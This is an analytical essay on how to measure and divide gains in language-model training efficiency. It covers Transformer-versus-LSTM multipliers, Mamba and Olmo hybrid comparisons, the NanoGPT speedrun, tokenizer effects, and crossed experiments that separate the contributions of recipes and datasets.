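Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that the multiplier over the LSTM grows as compute to the power of about 0.34. They take the compute of the largest models to grow 4.2× a year and find that the multiplier grows by 63% a year, which matches 4.2^0.34 ≈ 1.63. By the usual formula, their largest Transformer runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while they put the largest models of 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They are therefore extrapolating over nearly five orders of magnitude, and a power of 0.34 increases the multiplier more than 40-fold over that range.

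A small error in an exponent changes the multiplier a lot over that distance. The first version of the paper gives 0.094 as the Transformer's exponent, so a power of 0.34 implies about 0.070 for the LSTM. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.065 instead, the multiplier would grow about 140-fold.

There are good reasons to expect errors of that size. In the smallest Transformer, the table that encodes the vocabulary took up almost all of the 1.6 million parameters, leaving few for the layers under study. The LSTM had a single layer at every size. One layer worked best at around 10 million parameters but may be a poor choice for a much larger network. Every model processed only 128 tokens at a time, too few to test how well either design uses long documents.

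Earlier findings on whether architecture changes the exponent are also mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found little difference between several translation architectures, including one that combined LSTM and Transformer parts.

The extrapolation agrees moderately well with other estimates for 2017, when the Transformer appeared. In the first version, the Transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM was about 91× for the largest models of that year, compared with 60× from Ho and colleagues. This agreement doesn't confirm the extrapolation for 2023, because the largest models of 2017 were much closer in size to the models in the experiments than those of 2023 were.

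### The unexplained 6.5×

The target of 22,000× comes from Ho and colleagues' trend in published models and corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. A halving time of 9.2 months would give about 3,360× over the same nine years. A difference of less than two months in the halving time therefore explains the whole gap, and that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in their estimate.

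Better training text could explain the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, but in the first version of their paper they estimated a gain of about 3× from better datasets and about 1.6× from better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these give 4.8×, most of the missing 6.5×. However, the dataset estimate is based on benchmark scores, while the trend is based on perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text, where filtering the training data may help less. Many small, untested changes to the network or the training code could also explain the gap.

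The remainder also includes any error in the extrapolation. If the 3,360× figure is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the unexplained part could be anywhere from about 2× to 20×. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole remainder to data.

### Why the baseline matters

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish between a function that compares two training methods at every budget and a multiplier that describes one model at one budget. People often track the multiplier over time, which can be misleading when the function varies with the budget. The 63% yearly gain over the LSTM, for example, requires larger Transformers but no new inventions.

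The growing gap between Transformers and LSTMs is real, since an LSTM would need ever more compute to match a Transformer's quality. But no developer today is choosing between the two, so the useful baseline for a current decision is the best well-tuned Transformer available. Gains over that baseline are much smaller.

### Mamba and the Transformer at 8 billion parameters

Most matched comparisons use small models because each comparison requires at least two full training runs. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, ran a large comparison at Nvidia. They trained a Transformer, a Mamba model and its successor Mamba-2, each with a little over 8 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained a new Transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens. Within each set, the models had the same data and vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

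| Model | Training tokens | Average of five common tests | MMLU with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1T | 67.9 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1T | 68.1 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1T | 68.6 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5T | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5T | 70.6 | 48.7 |

After the shorter runs, on 1.1 trillion tokens, the two recurrent models were slightly ahead on the five common tests but barely above chance on MMLU. After the longer runs, Mamba-2 had almost caught up on MMLU and had a clearer lead on the other tests. A researcher who stopped after the shorter runs and looked only at MMLU would have rejected the design. The longer runs also used batches four times as large and a peak learning rate three times as high, so the extra text may not be the only reason for the change.

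Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Because both models trained on the same data, this is good evidence that the hybrid was better at that size and training length. The comparison can't give a compute multiplier, because that would require scores at several compute budgets.

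### Olmo Hybrid

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a newer hybrid model with the Olmo 3 Transformer. In Olmo 3 7B, three of every four layers use attention that covers only a limited span of preceding tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a recurrent design, and kept full attention in the rest.

A GDN layer stores what it has read in a matrix S. For each token, the network computes a key k, a value v, a query q and two numbers, α and β, between 0 and 1. It then updates the matrix and reads from it:

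S_new = α × S_old × (I − 2β × k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

output = S_new × q

I is the identity matrix, and multiplying S by it leaves S unchanged. Multiplying by α makes old content fade. The term with β weakens whatever the layer stored under the same key, or reverses its sign if β is above one half. The layer then writes the new value under that key and uses the query to look up an answer. S stays the same size however long the text is, while full attention keeps a record of every earlier token.

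In the main result, a model with 7 billion parameters matched Olmo 3 7B's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. These savings are equivalent to compute multipliers of about 1.5× and 2.0×.

However, the hybrid trained on the improved data mixture from Olmo 3 32B, while Olmo 3 7B trained on an earlier one. Their learning-rate schedules also differed, particularly towards the end. Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean" and report that early trial runs on the older mixture showed similar trends. Data is therefore unlikely to explain the hybrid's whole lead, but its share of the 1.5× or 2.0× is unknown.

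After pretraining, the hybrid led by 3.7 points on mathematics and 3.4 on multiple-choice science questions, but trailed by 2.5 on code and 1.7 on general question answering. It led on both code and general question answering after mid-training, for which it again used the mixture from the 32-billion-parameter model. Because the data and architecture changed together, either could have produced this pattern.

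### The fully matched Olmo runs

Merrill and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which all models had the same data, optimizer settings and evaluation. They trained a Transformer, a pure GDN model and the hybrid at seven sizes, nominally from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size, they measured loss after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 results per architecture. They averaged the loss over 11 held-out collections, including books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts.

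The researchers then fitted the usual formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to each architecture, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With all five constants free, the estimates were too uncertain to show which constants differed between architectures. When the researchers fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture, B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the Transformer (88.7 to 102.0). A lower B means the model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. On its own, this difference would cut the tokens needed by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8.

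Merrill and colleagues use the full fitted curves to project token savings of about 1.3× at 1 billion parameters, 1.7× at 7 billion and 1.9× at 70 billion. These projections are less certain than the small-scale results. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower than the Transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The formula was also off by about 0.03 in predicting the loss of Olmo 3 32B, an error nearly as large as the projected difference between the two architectures.

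The group proposes that GDN and attention together can carry out computations that neither can do alone, so the hybrid learns more from each token. In artificial tests, reversing the sign of stored content was important for this ability. But removing this sign reversal from the language models hardly changed the scaling trends. The researchers acknowledge that some other property of GDN may be responsible for the gain.

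### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest run through the code repository *modded nanogpt* provides a longer record of improvements on fixed data. Contestants try to train a network to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a filtered web collection, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The repository includes a script that downloads a prepared sample of the text. The contest started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

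METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined 77 training-time records that participants set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. Ideas that participants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and new inventions 1.6×.

A better dataset can't explain much of the 31× gain, and architecture accounts for only part of it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how, by mid-2025, the record code combined architectural changes, such as skip connections between distant layers, with a new optimizer called Muon, lower-precision arithmetic and faster communication between processors. One record gained 30% by moving to a new software library for attention.

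The contest also measures time instead of compute. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach, which both find that compute efficiency on this task has improved by 1.6× to 1.7× a year since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Over seven years, that is 27× to 41×. Whitfill estimates that training time on the same hardware fell by 707×, so the remaining factor of about 17 to 26 would come from running more operations per second.

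Individual architectural gains are now tiny. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record training time of 81.2 seconds. The main change, a learnable gate on each attention head, let the team cut 30 training steps and save 0.6 seconds, less than 1%. The change followed dozens of failed experiments, which do not appear in the list of records.

METR warns that results at this size may not hold for models a thousand times larger. Some do transfer. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon. But because Muon is an optimizer, its success provides little evidence about whether the contest's architectural changes also work at scale.

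### Poorly tuned baselines

Architectures trained on the same data can still be tuned unequally. Gundlach and colleagues first trained a small LSTM with the dropout settings that specialists had recommended. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random to prevent memorization, and those settings suited the small datasets of the time. On plentiful web text, turning dropout off lowered the LSTM's best loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If they had kept the recommended settings, they would have credited the Transformer with a much larger lead.

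Plain gradient descent shows the same problem. The group found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained this way with batch sizes larger than 128. With a batch size of 64 and high momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, gradient descent was only 1.67× less efficient than AdamW.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues observe that the inventors of a method usually report larger gains than later researchers who test it alongside other methods. Inventors have more reason to tune their own design carefully than to tune its rival.

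Both large hybrid studies used shared settings instead of tuning each architecture separately. Waleffe and colleagues justified this with small trials in which Mamba and the Transformer worked best with similar values. Merrill and colleagues took most of their settings from Olmo 3, which probably favoured the Transformer if it favoured either. But they also in effect tuned the hybrid, by trying versions with different recurrent layers, shares of attention and attention positions and keeping the best. This selection is unlikely to explain the hybrid's lead, because at the larger sizes the hybrids with regularly spaced GDN layers beat the Transformer at all three shares of attention tested.

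Mistakes in the code can have a similar effect. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an AI agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that human participants had missed for months.

### Unequal tokenizers

Loss per token is comparable only when the tokens are the same. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each prediction harder but requires fewer of them. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the original text:

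bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.6 nats per token, while another splits the same text into 200 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. The second model predicts the text better, at 0.87 bits per byte against 0.94 for the first, even though its loss per token is higher.

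This makes the losses comparable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the architecture, because longer tokens also reduce the compute needed to process the same text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding by Ali and colleagues that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. Most of the architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than that.

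### Rankings that change with scale or data

In the Olmo experiments, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers beat the Transformer at most sizes but fell behind at 1 billion parameters. Models with one attention layer in eight did best or nearly best up to 190 million parameters, but one in four was better from 600 million, so a design chosen from the smallest models would have been the wrong one for larger ones.

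When Merrill and colleagues measured how well the models predicted answers to mathematics, code and general questions, the winning hybrid's lead over the Transformer shrank between the 760-million and 1-billion sizes. The hybrid needed 0.717 bits per byte against the Transformer's 0.747 at the smaller size, and 0.669 against 0.682 at the larger, so its lead fell from 0.030 to 0.013. The fitted loss curves nevertheless project growing savings. The size labels are approximate, and the "760M" hybrid had 948 million parameters. Comparing models by label ignores this difference, while the scaling curves account for it by using actual parameter counts and compute.

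The kind of text should matter too. In the artificial tests, Transformers retrieved one item from a long list almost perfectly but failed when they had to track a long series of updates. Pure GDN models had the opposite strengths. A dataset full of long documents that refer back to exact names may therefore favour attention, while a dataset of text describing things whose state keeps changing may favour recurrence. Averaging over 11 collections makes a result more representative but can hide such differences.

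### Speed, memory and stability

Two architectures can use the same number of operations and still take very different amounts of time. In Waleffe and colleagues' shorter runs, Mamba was almost three times slower than Mamba-2, so they left it out of the longer ones. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, reduces training time without reducing the number of operations. A developer can adjust for this with

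time multiplier = compute multiplier × (new operations per second / old operations per second)

A new design that needs 1.5 times less compute but runs at 80% of the old speed makes training only 1.2 times faster. Merrill and colleagues avoided this problem by matching speeds in advance. Their first 7B hybrid design processed 7,700 tokens per second, compared with 8,000 for the Transformer, so they removed two of the hybrid's 32 heads (the parallel units within each layer), which raised its speed to 8,200.

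Some changes matter mainly because they make training more reliable. Gundlach and colleagues note that several of the normalization methods and learning-rate schedules they tested saved little compute but made runs more stable. If a failed run wastes a week of training, the developer still pays for that compute, but the finished model's total doesn't include it.

The largest savings from recurrent layers may come after training. A GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 MiB of information about the text so far, compared with 16 MiB for a limited-range attention layer and 512 MiB for a full attention layer reading 32,000 tokens. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that their hybrid would generate text up to eight times faster than the Transformer. A company that serves millions of users might choose such a design even if it saved no training compute.

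## Crossing model recipes with datasets to divide the gain

When a developer changes the architecture and the data together, researchers can run a crossed experiment to divide the gain between them. They train every model recipe on every dataset, including combinations that no developer released, such as an old recipe on new text. Training two architectures on the same text isn't enough to divide the gain, because it only shows how much the new architecture gains on that text.

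### Shares that depend on the order

Suppose researchers cross two recipes with two datasets and measure how much compute each combination needs to reach the same score. These numbers are invented:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 20 |
| New recipe | 40 | 10 |

Changing both the recipe and the dataset reduces the compute from 100 to 10, a gain of 10×. If the recipe changes first, it contributes 2.5× (100 to 40) and the data then contributes 4× (40 to 10). If the data changes first, it contributes 5× (100 to 20) and the recipe then contributes 2× (20 to 10). The two gains multiply to 10× in either order, so we can't use the total to choose an order.

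A common compromise is to average each factor's gain over the two orders. Because the gains multiply, the right average is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two values. The recipe's gain is then √(2.5 × 2), or about 2.24×, and the data's is √(4 × 5), or about 4.47×. These still multiply to 10×, and the data accounts for 65% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With two factors, this is the Shapley method that Ho and colleagues used for their breakdown.

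The order matters because the two gains overlap. Measured separately from the old starting point, they would multiply to 12.5×, but together they give only 10×. Statisticians call such a departure an interaction. Averaging splits it equally between the recipe and the data, which can hide something important. Take a second invented table:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 50 |
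| New recipe | 100 | 10 |

The averages are again 2.24× for the recipe and 4.47× for the data, but here the new recipe gives no gain on the old data and a 5× gain on the new data. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from the averages alone, so it is better to publish all four numbers.

Usually only one order is relevant to a practical decision. A developer who already has the new dataset wants to know how much the new recipe adds, which is 2× in the first table and 5× in the second. Averages are more useful for describing past progress, in which recipes and datasets improved together.

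### Patel and Han's grid

Patel and Han published a crossed experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public dataset to represent the state of the art. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web collection. They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

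They scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained every model with GPT-2's tokenizer, on sequences of 2,048 tokens and in batches of about 262,000 tokens. For each combination and budget, they tried several splits of compute between parameters and tokens, and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. Their figures therefore exclude any gain from learning to split compute better, which both Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. count as progress.

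Patel and Han put most of their tuning effort into the peak learning rate. For most recipes, they searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to predict it for other combinations. For OLMo 2, they used the values its developers had published for small models. They checked at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that the predicted rates were at or near the best.

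At the largest budget, they found a gain of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from recipes. The totals in the last column of this table follow from the yearly rates over six years:

| What changed | Gain per year | Interval | Total, 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× | 12× |
| Recipe only | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× | 3.7× |
| Both together | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | 15× |

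Each point on the scaling curves behind these figures comes from at least three runs with different random seeds, while each of the 49 combinations in the grid was run once. The intervals cover one standard deviation on either side and come from repeating the whole calculation on simulated scores. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty about recipes to be larger, because they could tune only a few settings.

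Data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Because gains multiply, shares should be calculated from logarithms, and log 12.0 is about 66% of log 12.0 plus log 3.7. The headline figure, that 3.24 times more of the gain came from data, is 12.0 divided by 3.7, which makes data's share sound like three-quarters.

The remaining third includes changes to training settings as well as architecture. Between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, developers changed the network's encoding of word order, normalization and activation function. They also improved the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and initial parameter values, and added a penalty that keeps the outputs from growing too large. Patel and Han changed all of these together from one year's recipe to the next. None of their models combines OLMo 2's network with GPT-2's training settings, so their grid can't show how much of the 3.7× comes from architecture.

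### A product of 44× and a measured 15×

The separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× multiply to about 44×. When Patel and Han changed the recipe and the dataset together, they measured 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Random error could explain part of this threefold gap but probably not all of it, because the lower ends of the separate intervals multiply to about 26×, while the upper end of the joint interval is about 20×.

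The gap is surprising because Patel and Han also report that recipes and datasets hardly interact. They fitted an equation in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points, and it explained 88% of the variance in the 49 scores. If gains add in points, one might expect them to multiply in compute.

When gains add in points, their compute multipliers multiply only if the scaling curves are straight when score is plotted against the logarithm of compute. Suppose a new recipe adds 3 points, new data adds 6, and the two together add 9. Researchers convert these gains to compute multipliers by reducing the new model's compute until its score falls to the old level. Suppose the first tenfold cut lowers the score by 6 points and the next lowers it by 12, because models that small are close to guessing on some of the tests. The recipe's 3 points then offset a 3.2× cut in compute,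 and the data's 6 points offset a 10× cut. The combined 9 points offset a 17.8× cut, which is less than the 31.6× obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

The 88% is also consistent with a real interaction between recipe and data. It describes all 49 combinations, but the joint gain depends on only two of them: the oldest recipe on the oldest data and the newest on the newest. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points on OLMES, the gap between 44× and 15× is only 2.4 points. One run per combination is not enough to tell whether a difference that small is interaction or noise. An additive equation with this many constants would also explain about a quarter of the variance in 49 random scores, and correcting for that lowers the 88% to 84%.

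A third possibility is that the three figures have different baselines. Patel and Han don't say in the text which dataset they held fixed to get 3.7×, which recipe they held fixed to get 12.0×, or at which budget they measured the joint gain. If they compared recipes on a recent dataset, for example, the figures don't belong in the same two-by-two table.

If they do share a baseline, the table looks like this, with GPT-2 on OpenWebText set to 100:

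| | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 recipe | 100 | 8.3 |
| OLMo 2 recipe | 27 | 6.7 |

On the new data, the new recipe would then add only about 1.25×. Data would account for 92% of the total gain if it changed first and 52% if it changed second, averaging 72%. Such overlap is common, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined changes to the network. On this reading, the recipe would contribute less than the headline suggests.

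### Whether OLMES favours the newer datasets

In the grid, the Pile did worse than OpenWebText, although it is newer, far larger and more varied. Patel and Han explain that medical papers, code, patents and parliamentary records do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. That is plausible, but it means that OLMES scores barely reflect what a model learns from those sources. The Pile might have done much better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or legal knowledge.

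UltraFineWeb may benefit from the same preference. Patel and Han describe its filtering as more sophisticated than earlier methods, citing as an example a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance. If that performance is measured on tests like those in OLMES, part of the 12.0× comes from a closer match between the data and the tests. The match can matter a great deal, since the text the Apple researchers selected for ten benchmarks did no better than unfiltered text on 39 others. Patel and Han acknowledge that coding or problem-solving benchmarks would have given very different numbers.

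The experiment's small scale affects both shares, though not always in the same direction. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP can train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so even the largest runs could avoid repeating text. At 10²¹ FLOP, the same ratio requires 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes over OpenWebText. Newer datasets would then also have the advantage of size, which is why Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText eventually.

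Better filtering, by contrast, probably matters less in larger models, as the Apple researchers' results suggested. Patel and Han expect this too, and argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible. As developers added parameters and processors, gradients exploded, memory ran out and training became too slow, and much of model research went into solving these problems. A change that keeps a 10²⁵ FLOP run from collapsing may save no compute in a 10¹⁹ FLOP run. Even so, instability appeared in their own small runs, where the GPT-3 recipe's gradients spiked suddenly on the Pile.

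Benchmarks at this scale can also miss gains from architecture. Allen-Zhu carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained them on 100 billion tokens, and found that most architectures scored about the same. Those runs used nearly 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. The advantage of Canon layers became clear only at 1 to 2 trillion tokens, where the worst model with them beat the best one without them at every size. In models with 8 billion parameters, Canon layers reduced the training tokens needed for a given MMLU score by about 30%.

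The two-thirds share is therefore an estimate for small models answering easy questions in English. It also depends on which recipe and dataset represent each year. Patel and Han chose ones they thought typical and don't claim to have found the best available.

### Choosing a measure when the datasets differ

A reader of Patel and Han's article objected that they should have compared the models by perplexity instead of benchmark scores. The objection is reasonable for recipes trained on the same dataset. GPT-NeoX, a recipe from the middle of their series, beat GPT-2 on OLMES at the smaller budgets but scored below it at 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-NeoX still had a lower held-out loss than GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, so the reversal on OLMES may well be noise.

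When models are trained on different datasets, how they compare on perplexity depends on the text used to measure it. Training loss is the least suitable measure, because easy training text lowers it regardless of what the model has learned.

Loss on one fixed text isn't neutral either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues crossed Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba with three datasets, using models of about 420 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. Lower numbers are better, and the last column gives the loss on correct answers, averaged over five benchmarks:

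| Training data and architecture | Pile text | FineWeb-Edu text | RefinedWeb text | SlimPajama text | Benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Llama | 3.89 | 2.90 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu, Mamba | 4.02 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Pile, Llama | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 4.68 |
| Pile, Mamba | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.76 | 3.50 | 4.70 |
| C4, Llama | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 4.78 |
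| C4, Mamba | 4.13 | 3.31 | 3.85 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

Models trained on the Pile predict Pile text better than models trained on FineWeb-Edu do, by more than a full point, and the reverse is true on FineWeb-Edu text. None of the six models trained on RefinedWeb or SlimPajama. The Pile models are roughly level with the FineWeb-Edu models on one of these datasets and clearly better on the other. Yet the FineWeb-Edu models are far better at predicting benchmark answers. If Patel and Han had used loss on a varied set of texts instead of benchmark scores, the Pile might have looked much better, and data's share of the gain could have been quite different.

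The ranking of the datasets also varies by benchmark, which the average doesn't show. Most of FineWeb-Edu's lead comes from MMLU, where models trained on it had a loss of about 2.2, compared with 4.5 or more for models trained on the other datasets. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the C4 models did best.

Switching datasets changed the average loss on benchmark answers by up to 0.87, while switching architectures changed it by at most 0.16. After training on FineWeb-Edu, the two architectures had equal loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but Mamba had lower loss on the benchmark answers and Llama had lower loss on Pile text. A slightly smaller pair of models showed the same pattern. Equal loss on the training distribution is therefore a good but imperfect guide to equal ability.

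Testing on several outside texts instead of one shows how broad an improvement is. A gain on all of news, code, forum posts and scientific papers is probably general, while a gain on only one may just reflect a closer match with the training text. Researchers should report the result for each text separately, since any average depends on how they weight the texts.

Even then, loss counts every token equally, while a benchmark may depend on only a few of them. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that open models with the same validation loss can score differently on MMLU and BBH. It proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability. That should improve predictions, but if researchers use benchmark results to choose the weights, the measure is no longer independent of the benchmarks.

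Lourie and colleagues see a basic obstacle to small-scale research on data. Loss can't be used to compare the abilities of models trained on different data, and benchmark scores often don't follow a regular enough trend to replace it.

### Predicting one loss from another

Losses on different texts aren't interchangeable, but they are related in a regular way. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 528 models with one recipe, 88 on each of six datasets. One dataset was entirely code and others contained almost none. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and each used up to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

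They paired models that had the same number of parameters and tokens but different training data, and compared each model's loss on its own dataset. The losses followed

L₁ − E₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

where L₀ and L₁ are the two models' losses, and E₀ and E₁ are the losses that would remain at any scale. The exponent κ was always close to 1, between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. The part of the loss that scale can remove therefore shrinks at a similar rate on very different datasets, but its size differs. The fitted curves also predicted the losses of larger models that used about 20 times as much compute.

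If κ is 1 and K is 0.55, the first dataset's removable loss is 55% of the other's. This may be only because its text is easier to predict, so K is not a measure of data quality.

The formula also implies that the best division of compute between parameters and tokens is the same for every dataset. If that holds generally, researchers running a crossed experiment could find it once for each recipe instead of once for each combination of recipe and dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with only one recipe and warn that it may not hold for others.

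Testing models on text from datasets they weren't trained on showed limits to what scale can do. As models trained on text with little or no code got better at predicting that text, their predictions of code improved more and more slowly. According to the fitted curves, even a model of unlimited scale trained on one dataset could remain much worse at predicting text from another dataset than a model trained directly on it. On benchmark questions, by contrast, each further reduction in training loss often brought a larger improvement than the last in the loss on correct answers.

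Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the recipe as well, and fitted the same kind of curve to each model's losses on two texts. They got nearly the same curve when they changed the tokenizer, the model size, the context length, the learning rate or its schedule. Removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. A few published models didn't fit the pattern, perhaps because they used one set of parameters both to read tokens and to predict them, but the group didn't test this.

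Compute doesn't appear in these curves, so they don't show that architecture is unimportant for efficiency. A model with a better architecture can reach the same point on a curve with less compute. The two studies suggest that the recipe mostly affects how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, while the data affects how well a model with that loss performs on other text and on benchmarks. An experiment that measures only one of these effects will underestimate the contribution of either the recipe or the data.

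### An estimate from GPT-2 replications

*Measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's group, provides a partial check on Patel and Han's figures. It estimates recipe gains from the NanoGPT speedrun, where the data is fixed, and data gains from later attempts to reproduce GPT-2.

The speedrun's gain of about 1.6× a year would come to about 17× over six years, far more than the 3.7× Patel and Han found for recipes. But Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments imply a gain of only 2.85× between 2019 and 2023, or 1.3× a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.24×. The post suggests that some speedrun improvements work only at the speedrun's scale or exploit the details of the contest. Contestants have also spent two years tuning for one target, while Patel and Han could tune each recipe only lightly.

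For data, the post relies on work by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 model by training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and matched the smallest model's score with fewer than 10 billion. OpenAI probably trained both models on about 100 billion tokens, so the apparent savings in tokens are 3× to 4× for the largest model and about 10× for the smallest.

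Better text accounts for only part of those savings. OpenAI probably repeated its dataset about ten times, and it trained the smallest model for longer than was efficient. Allowing for this, the post's author puts the gain from data quality alone at 2× to 4×, which would make data and recipes about equally important. However, OpenAI never published GPT-2's exact token count, and HellaSwag is a single benchmark that FineWeb-Edu may happen to suit. The estimate is too rough to overturn Patel and Han's, but it shows that "data" can mean the quality of the text, the amount of it, or how sensibly a developer uses it.

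### A design for a better experiment

An improved version of Patel and Han's experiment would separate the architecture from the rest of the recipe. Researchers could cross two architectures with two sets of training settings and three datasets, for 12 combinations. One dataset would be old. The other two would come from the same new crawl, one filtered without reference to any benchmark and the other to raise benchmark scores. The difference between those two would show how much of the data gain depends on choosing text to suit the benchmarks. All three datasets should contain the same number of distinct tokens, so that none has the advantage of needing less repetition.

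Synthetic text, which Patel and Han left out, could be a fourth dataset. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes one way to produce it, in which a small assistant model writes up to 16 paraphrases of each document. That study doesn't count the compute spent on paraphrasing. An experiment about efficiency should include that compute in its total, or at least report it separately.

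Researchers could run the 12 recipe-dataset combinations at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with three random seeds each, for about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Trying 64 combinations of settings for each at the two smallest budgets would add about 0.8 × 10²² FLOP. The total compute is about the same as for one of Allen-Zhu's runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which cost roughly $100,000. Searching for the best model size at each budget would take additional compute.

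It makes sense to concentrate the tuning on small models, where fewer settings work well. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and found that about 8% of them came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Giving every recipe the same number of trials isn't always enough. When they compared two positions for the normalization layers, the older one was harder to tune, and they gave it about four times as many trials at the smaller sizes. A sensible rule is to continue until further trials stop helping, and to publish how many each recipe needed. Researchers should choose settings by the loss on held-out data from the training dataset, so that benchmarks don't influence the tuning.

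Testing more datasets would show whether the result depends on the particular ones chosen. *DataDecide* (2025) shows that this is feasible, with models trained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer training runs. After training many models on one dataset, they trained only eight on another and used the relationship between losses on the two datasets to estimate the second scaling curve. The estimate was almost as accurate as one fitted to a full set of 88 models. Researchers would have to check the method on each recipe before relying on it.

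Loss on held-out text is the most precise measure for comparing recipes on the same dataset. To compare datasets, researchers need several outside texts and a set of benchmarks that nobody used to build any of the datasets, and they need to choose both before training starts. They should also add a few tests of basic skills, because Allen-Zhu found that some models without ordinary attention matched or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks but couldn't reliably find a person's birth year in a passage of 500 tokens.

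The target score should lie within the range that every combination reached, so that no multiplier depends on extrapolation. Three factors can be changed in six orders, and the researchers should report the range of each factor's share across those orders as well as its average. They should also publish the compute needed for every combination and calculate the separate and joint gains from the same baseline, which would prevent a discrepancy like the one between 44× and 15×.

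Testing whether the shares hold in larger models would require only the four combinations of the oldest and newest recipes with the oldest and newest data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens for each combination, at two learning rates, would take eight runs and cost about $800,000. OpenWebText is far too small for runs of that length, so the old data would have to come from a larger dataset, such as an early filtered web crawl.
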